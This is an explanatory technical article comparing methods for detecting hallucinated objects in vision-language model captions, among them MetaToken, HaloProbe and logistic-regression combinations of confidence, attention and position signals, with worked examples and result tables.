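The simpler of the two classifiers in *MetaToken* is logistic regression. It first rescales each feature so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. It then multiplies each feature $x_k$ by a learned weight $w_k$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the sum into the probability that the object is hallucinated:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_k w_k x_k)}}$$

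Suppose $b$ is −2 and only three features matter, with weights of 0.8 for NLL, −1.2 for occurrence and −0.5 for image attention. An average object has a sum of −2, which gives a 12% probability that it is hallucinated. Another object has an NLL one standard deviation above average, an occurrence half a standard deviation below and attention one standard deviation below. These add 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, so the sum is −0.1 and the probability is 48%. Three moderate deviations together make the probability four times as high.

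The other classifier, gradient boosting, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It can learn rules that a weighted sum can't express, such as that a low token probability matters more for an object mentioned only once.

The paper tested four models from 2023 on 5,000 COCO images, with 80% of the captions for training and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The table compares log probability and entropy, each used alone in a logistic regression, with gradient boosting on all 42 features:

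| Model | Hallucination rate | AUROC, log probability | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, all features | AUPRC, log probability | AUPRC, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 10.4% | 73.5% | 65.5% | 89.9% | 27.1% | 56.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 30.2% | 71.8% | 66.0% | 88.9% | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6% | 67.3% | 60.8% | 89.7% | 26.3% | 57.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.7% | 70.5% | 62.7% | 91.0% | 37.5% | 72.6% |

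The combination raised AUROC by 16 to 22 points over log probability alone. Logistic regression on all the features came within 1.6 AUROC points of gradient boosting for every model, so most of the gain came from the additional features rather than from complex rules.

Log probability did better than entropy here because the models sampled their captions, and only log probability reflects whether the chosen word was improbable. In a repeat of the test with beam search on InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl, the two scores performed within a point of each other.

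The classifier's probabilities were also well calibrated. For example, about 30% of the objects given a 30% probability of being hallucinated were hallucinated. The average gap between predicted and actual rates was between 0.8 and 2.0 percentage points. A raw NLL is not a probability of hallucination, so it can't be read this way. Computing the features took about 0.07 seconds per image.

For LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl, *MetaToken* also tested a feature from outside the captioning process. It used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, to compare the image with the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the object's name. Adding this feature raised the AUROC of gradient boosting by 1.5 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 2.2 for mPLUG-Owl, so the classifier's 42 features had not captured everything the image could reveal about an object.

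### Better flags for a correction system

The paper also used its classifier, instead of LURE's cut-offs for NLL and position, to choose which words to send to LURE's revisor. On InstructBLIP's captions, LURE's cut-offs caught 76.5% of the hallucinated objects but also flagged 42.2% of the real ones. The classifier, when set to catch 80% of the hallucinated objects, flagged only 15.9% of the real ones.

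Whether the additional precision helped depended on how reliable the revisor was compared with the captioning model. InstructBLIP hallucinated less than MiniGPT-4, which the revisor is based on, so each unnecessary rewrite risked adding an error. LURE raised InstructBLIP's CHAIRi from 10.4% to 10.9%, while the classifier's stricter flags, set to catch 70% of hallucinated objects, lowered it to 9.8%. For mPLUG-Owl, which hallucinated far more, LURE lowered the rate from 30.2% to 14.2%, and the classifier lowered it to 13.1% when set to catch 80%. Flagging every object lowered it most, to 12.1%, which suggests that a detector adds little when the revisor is much more reliable than the captioning model.

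### MetaToken as a baseline in 2026

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, tested MetaToken's features on three models as a baseline for a new detector. Their detector measures how scattered the attention is over parts of the image and how closely the object's hidden state matches individual parts. It doesn't use output probabilities. These are the AUROC values on COCO captions:

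| Model | MetaToken, logistic regression | MetaToken, gradient boosting | SVAR | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57% | 72% | 75% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69% | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 60% | 72% | 87% | 94% |

Nguyen and colleagues tested MetaToken with gradient boosting on LLaVA-1.5 and got an AUROC 19 points lower than in the original paper. They used a different prompt and decoding method, and their labels also differed because they had GPT-4o identify the hallucinated objects. They also replaced the probability difference with the token probability, since the difference is always zero under greedy decoding.

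These changes don't fully explain the low figures. Logistic regression on 42 features, including log probability, should do at least about as well as log probability alone. Yet it reached only 57% for LLaVA-1.5, while NLL alone reached 72.4% for the same model in the tests by Chen and colleagues. SVAR's figures also vary within the paper by Nguyen and colleagues, from 75% in the main comparison to 85.1% in an experiment that adds their own features to it. The table shows that MetaToken doesn't always reproduce its original results, but it is weak evidence that the features have stopped working on newer models.

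On POPE's yes/no questions, MetaToken came much closer to the new detector, with an AUROC of 73% compared with 75%. SVAR scored 37%, worse than guessing. MetaToken's result agrees with the finding that confidence is often more useful for direct questions than for captions.

Chen and colleagues list another recent classifier of this kind, from *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* by Azachi and colleagues (2025), where NTPs are next-token probabilities. Results for such classifiers can be compared with the figures here only if both are for single objects. A classifier that judges whole statements can correctly reject "a man sits at a desk with a laptop" without identifying the laptop as the false part.

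### HaloProbe: separating position from the other evidence

A classifier that receives position and thousands of internal signals may rely on position and learn little from the rest. Zohrabi and colleagues designed their detector, HaloProbe, to prevent this by splitting the task between two networks and then combining their outputs.

The main network, $f$, uses attention and confidence to estimate whether an object is real. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it receives 4,096 attention values, which record how strongly each attention head in each layer attends to its top 20 image patches and how evenly it spreads that attention. Half of these values come from the step at which the model writes the object and half from the next step. As confidence measures, the network also receives the entropy, the largest logit and the largest probability, computed from the 100 highest logits.

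$f$ also receives the position and the number of mentions, but its training data are balanced so that neither predicts whether an object is real. If 95 of 100 objects at some position are real, the training procedure repeats the five hallucinated ones until there are as many of them as real ones. It does the same for objects with the same number of mentions. $f$ therefore has to use the internal signals to reduce its errors.

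The other network, $g$, receives only position and the number of mentions. It learns from the original, unbalanced data and gives the probability that an object is real before the internal signals are considered.

Bayes' rule combines the two. In balanced data, the odds before looking at the internal signals are even, so the odds from $f$ measure only how much those signals favour a real object:

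$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{p(\text{internal signals} \mid \text{real, position, mentions})}{p(\text{internal signals} \mid \text{hallucinated, position, mentions})}$$

Multiplying these odds by the original odds, $g/(1-g)$, and converting the result into a probability gives

$$p(\text{real}) = \frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

For example, suppose the internal signals point slightly towards a hallucination, with $f = 0.4$. If the object comes early in the caption and $g = 0.9$, the probability that it is real is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 0.86. If it comes late and $g = 0.6$, the probability for the same $f$ is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.24), or 0.50.

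### What each signal contributes to HaloProbe

Zohrabi and colleagues tested the contribution of each signal on LLaVA-1.5-7B by replacing it with random noise:

| Signals available | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 93.5% |
| All except confidence | 92.9% |
| All except the number of mentions | 92.7% |
| All except whether it is the first mention | 92.6% |
| Attention and confidence only | 92.1% |
| All except position | 92.0% |
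| All except attention | 82.8% |
| Position and mentions only | 81.7% |
| None | 50.1% |

Confidence added 0.6 points when attention was available and 1.1 points when it wasn't. Attention added more than 10 points in either case. The values for individual heads and layers are evidently informative, even though average attention hardly separates real from invented objects at the same position.

Small differences in this table mean little. Replacing position alone lowered the AUROC slightly more than replacing it together with the number of mentions and the first-mention marker, which only random variation would plausibly explain. A gain of 0.6 points is larger than that discrepancy but still small, and the table gives no margins of error.

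In a separate test on data balanced by position, where position could not help identify hallucinated objects, $f$ reached an AUROC of 87.7%, compared with 92.3% on the natural data. Position therefore helps, but most of the detector's ability comes from the internal signals. A network trained on unbalanced data had almost the same AUROC on the balanced test, 87.6%, but its accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 77.6% for $f$. In this test, balanced training hardly changed how the detector ranked objects and mainly gave probabilities that worked better with a fixed cut-off.

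### Editing captions with HaloProbe

HaloProbe can improve captions in two ways. In the first, the program marks every object that the detector classifies as hallucinated, then sends the caption to GPT-5 with instructions to remove only those objects and fix the grammar. GPT-5 doesn't receive the image, so the result depends on the detector.

In the second, the captioning model writes five possible continuations of up to 20 tokens, and the program keeps the one with the lowest score:

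$$S = n_{\text{hal}} + s_{\text{hal}} - 0.1\,(n_{\text{real}} + s_{\text{real}})$$

Here $n$ is the number of objects that HaloProbe assigns to each class, and $s$ is the sum of its probabilities for them. The factor of 0.1 means one hallucinated object counts about as much as ten real ones. The process then repeats from the chosen continuation until the caption ends. This produces natural text without an external editor, but the model must generate about five times as much text.

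The table gives the share of captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIRs) for 500 COCO images, and the F1 score, which reflects both accuracy and coverage. Editing starts from greedy captions, and selection is compared with ordinary beam search.

| Model | CHAIRs, editing | F1, editing | CHAIRs, selection | F1, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6% → 17.6% | 75.1% → 75.2% | 52.0% → 25.2% | 74.6% → 76.1% |
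| Shikra | 53.0% → 15.6% | 72.4% → 73.4% | 44.2% → 19.6% | 74.5% → 74.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.6% → 11.8% | 69.4% → 70.3% | 31.6% → 10.3% | 69.2% → 69.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8% → 12.2% | 74.6% → 74.6% | 25.8% → 15.6% | 74.9% → 75.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6% → 16.6% | 74.5% → 75.7% | 34.6% → 15.0% | 73.7% → 74.0% |

Both methods cut the share of affected captions by at least 39% for every model, including the two newer ones, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. F1 scores stayed about the same or rose slightly.

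If F1 stays steady after hallucinated objects are removed, the edits must have removed some real objects too, because the gain in accuracy would otherwise have raised F1. For LLaVA-1.5, editing lowered CHAIRi from 15.2% to 5.2%. If accuracy in the F1 score is 100% minus CHAIRi, coverage fell from about 67% to 62%. This loss is modest, and a blunter rule, such as deleting the last third of every caption, would probably reduce coverage much more.

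This test also favours HaloProbe, because CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the final scores. Annotators sometimes overlook small objects, and captions tend to mention them late. If the detector learns to reject such objects even when they are visible, the edits lower CHAIRs without making the captions more truthful. Measuring this effect would require people to check the removed objects against the photographs.

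The contribution of each signal looks very different for editing than for detection. The table shows CHAIRs for LLaVA-1.5 without some of HaloProbe's parts, averaged over the selection method and over edits of greedy and sampled captions:

| Version of the detector | Average CHAIRs |
|---|---|
| Complete | 19.4% |
| Without attention by head and layer | 22.0% |
| One network on unbalanced data, without $g$ | 25.8% |
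| Without position and mentions | 36.1% |

Removing the detailed attention values, the most valuable signal by AUROC, raised CHAIRs by only 2.6 points. Removing position and mentions lowered the detector's AUROC by just 1.4 points but raised CHAIRs by 16.7.

The cut-off probably explains much of this contrast. AUROC measures only the ranking of objects, while editing depends on how many objects fall on the wrong side of a fixed cut-off. Without position, every object starts with the same high probability of being real. A late object with $f = 0.2$ and $g = 0.6$ has a probability of 0.27 and is removed. If $g$ is instead the average, 0.85, the probability rises to 0.59 and the object stays. The version without position may therefore simply delete fewer objects. The results for these versions don't include F1, so it is unclear how many real objects each one removed. Zohrabi and colleagues also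 did not test editing without the confidence measures.

### Confidence added last

Chen and colleagues found a larger contribution from confidence. They trained logistic regressions on captions of 5,000 COCO training images by LLaVA-1.5-13B and tested them on 5,000 validation images. The first classifier used only position, and each later one added a group of scores. The order went from the scores most dependent on position to the least dependent:

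| Scores in the classifier | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 51% |
| + SVAR and PAS | 53% |
| + GLSim and Contextual Lens | 61% |
| + Internal Confidence | 66% |
| + NLL and entropy | 71% |

Random guessing would give 22.8%. The full combination also raised the AUROC from 83% for position alone to 89%. SVAR and PAS added almost nothing, as we would expect if they contain largely the same information as position. NLL and entropy, which are among the weakest detectors on their own, added as much as Internal Confidence and more than twice as much as the two attention scores.

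This is a demanding test because NLL and entropy were added last, after five internal-signal scores that could already have supplied the same information. The experiment doesn't show how much confidence would add directly after position, or how much NLL and entropy contribute separately. The full combination was also the best for the other models, but the size of the change at each step varied.

One likely reason for the gain is that NLL and entropy do relatively well on hallucinations that depend on the image, where the internal-signal scores lose their advantage.

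Combining NLL with an object's position in the caption can also correct a weakness of NLL. Words become easier to predict as the caption gets longer, so late objects can have a low NLL even when they are invented. Suppose that real objects have an NLL of 1.0 early in the caption and 0.4 late, while invented ones have 1.5 early and 0.9 late. By NLL alone, a late invented object seems more likely to be real than an early real one. A classifier that also uses position can add 0.6 to the NLL of late objects, so that all invented objects score 1.5 and all real ones score 1.0.

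### Why the two studies disagree about confidence

The 0.6 points for HaloProbe and the 5 points for the logistic regression are in different measures. AUROC weights all pairs of real and hallucinated objects equally, while AUPRC depends heavily on the objects ranked most suspicious. If confidence mainly removes real objects from the top of the ranking, AUPRC can rise considerably while AUROC hardly changes.

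In the example of two hallucinated objects among 100 real ones, if the hallucinated objects rank second and fourth, one real object ranks above the first and two rank above the second. Three of the 200 pairs are therefore in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 98.5%. The AUPRC is the average of 1/2 and 2/4, or 50%. Moving both hallucinated objects to the top raises the AUROC by only 1.5 points but doubles the AUPRC.

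The studies also differ in how detailed their other signals are. The logistic regression by Chen and colleagues had eight inputs, and each internal-signal score was a single number. HaloProbe used thousands of attention values, including values from the step after the object. When a model's confidence in the next word is low, its attention to the image may also follow a characteristic pattern, so HaloProbe could recover some of the information in the confidence measures from attention alone. Confidence adds less when the other signals are more detailed.

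The models also differed in how easily they could learn to use confidence. A logistic regression can readily find useful weights for two confidence inputs out of eight. HaloProbe's main network had three confidence inputs among 4,102 and was trained on the captions of only about 2,500 images. It may not have made full use of those three inputs, in which case the 0.6 points understate what they could add.

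Zohrabi and colleagues scored every mention of an object, whereas Chen and colleagues scored only the first. Repeated mentions mostly refer to real objects, and HaloProbe can recognise them from the number of mentions without using confidence. Excluding repeated mentions makes the task harder and leaves more errors that confidence can help correct.

*MetaToken* ranked log probability behind occurrence and attention but ahead of most other features, which places its finding between the two results. A direct comparison would be to train the same classifier on the same first mentions with and without confidence, using a few summary scores in one pair of runs and all the attention values in the other.

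### The labelled data that a combination needs

NLL and entropy can rank objects without training, but combining them with other signals requires labelled examples to learn the weights. *MetaToken* used captions of 4,000 images for each model, Zohrabi and colleagues about 2,500 and Chen and colleagues 5,000. Once trained, a detector can score new captions without image annotations.

Labeling captions for training is easy on COCO because its object annotations already exist and CHAIR can apply them automatically. Training *MetaToken* on BDD100K, a collection of street scenes, required a new list of synonyms for the dataset's ten object categories. With gradient boosting, the AUROC on BDD100K ranged from 87.4% to 92.1%, about the same as on COCO. For photographs with no object annotations, people would have to check every object in thousands of captions.

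For training a detector, the number of hallucinated examples matters more than the number of images. In the COCO data for *MetaToken*, InstructBLIP mentioned 5.6 objects per caption and hallucinated 10.4% of them, so 4,000 captions contained about 2,300 hallucinated objects. Training a detector for a better model takes more captions, because a model with half that hallucination rate would need twice as many to supply the same number of hallucinated objects.

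Label errors also affect training. MetaToken and HaloProbe don't receive the word itself as an input, so they can't learn a rule such as rejecting "orange". But if a caption correctly describes an orange jacket and "orange" is labelled as a hallucination, the classifier still learns that an object with high confidence and strong attention can be false. For newer models such as Qwen3-VL-8B, where these label errors are common, correcting the training labels could help more than adding another signal.

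### Moving a detector to another model or prompt

Neither *MetaToken* nor Zohrabi and colleagues tested a detector on a model other than the one that supplied its training data. HaloProbe's main network often can't be used with another model, because its inputs correspond to particular attention heads and layers. The 4,096 attention values come from LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers with 32 heads each. A model with a different number of layers or heads would need a different network, and even if the numbers match, there is no reason to expect the tenth head of one model to behave like the tenth head of another.

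A classifier that uses only NLL, entropy, position and the number of mentions has the same inputs for every model. It would also work with a commercial model whose interface returns token probabilities. HaloProbe without attention gives an indication of how well such a classifier would perform. Its AUROC was 82.8%, and its accuracy was 84.4%, slightly below the 84.6% of the version that received only noise. The classifier would still need new weights, or at least a new cut-off, for each model, because the same entropy can correspond to different risks in different models.

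Changing the prompt can make a detector less accurate even when the captioning model stays the same. When Chen and colleagues asked for small and hard-to-see objects first, hallucinations moved towards the start of the caption. A detector trained on ordinary captions would then overestimate the probability that early objects are real. In the earlier example, an early object with $f = 0.4$ had a 0.86 probability of being real. If the new prompt makes early objects as risky as late ones were before, the correct value is 0.50.

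Because HaloProbe uses two separate networks, this might be easier to repair. If the internal signals at a given position still mean the same thing, a user could keep $f$ and retrain only $g$, which has two inputs and so should need far fewer labelled captions. Retraining $g$ has limits, since even with balanced training HaloProbe was often wrong about objects in unusual positions.

A different task may need a different $g$. POPE's yes/no questions have no caption in which to measure position, so Zohrabi and colleagues based $g$ on the model's own answer. With this change, using the detector to decide the final answer raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the COCO questions from 86.8% to 90.7%.
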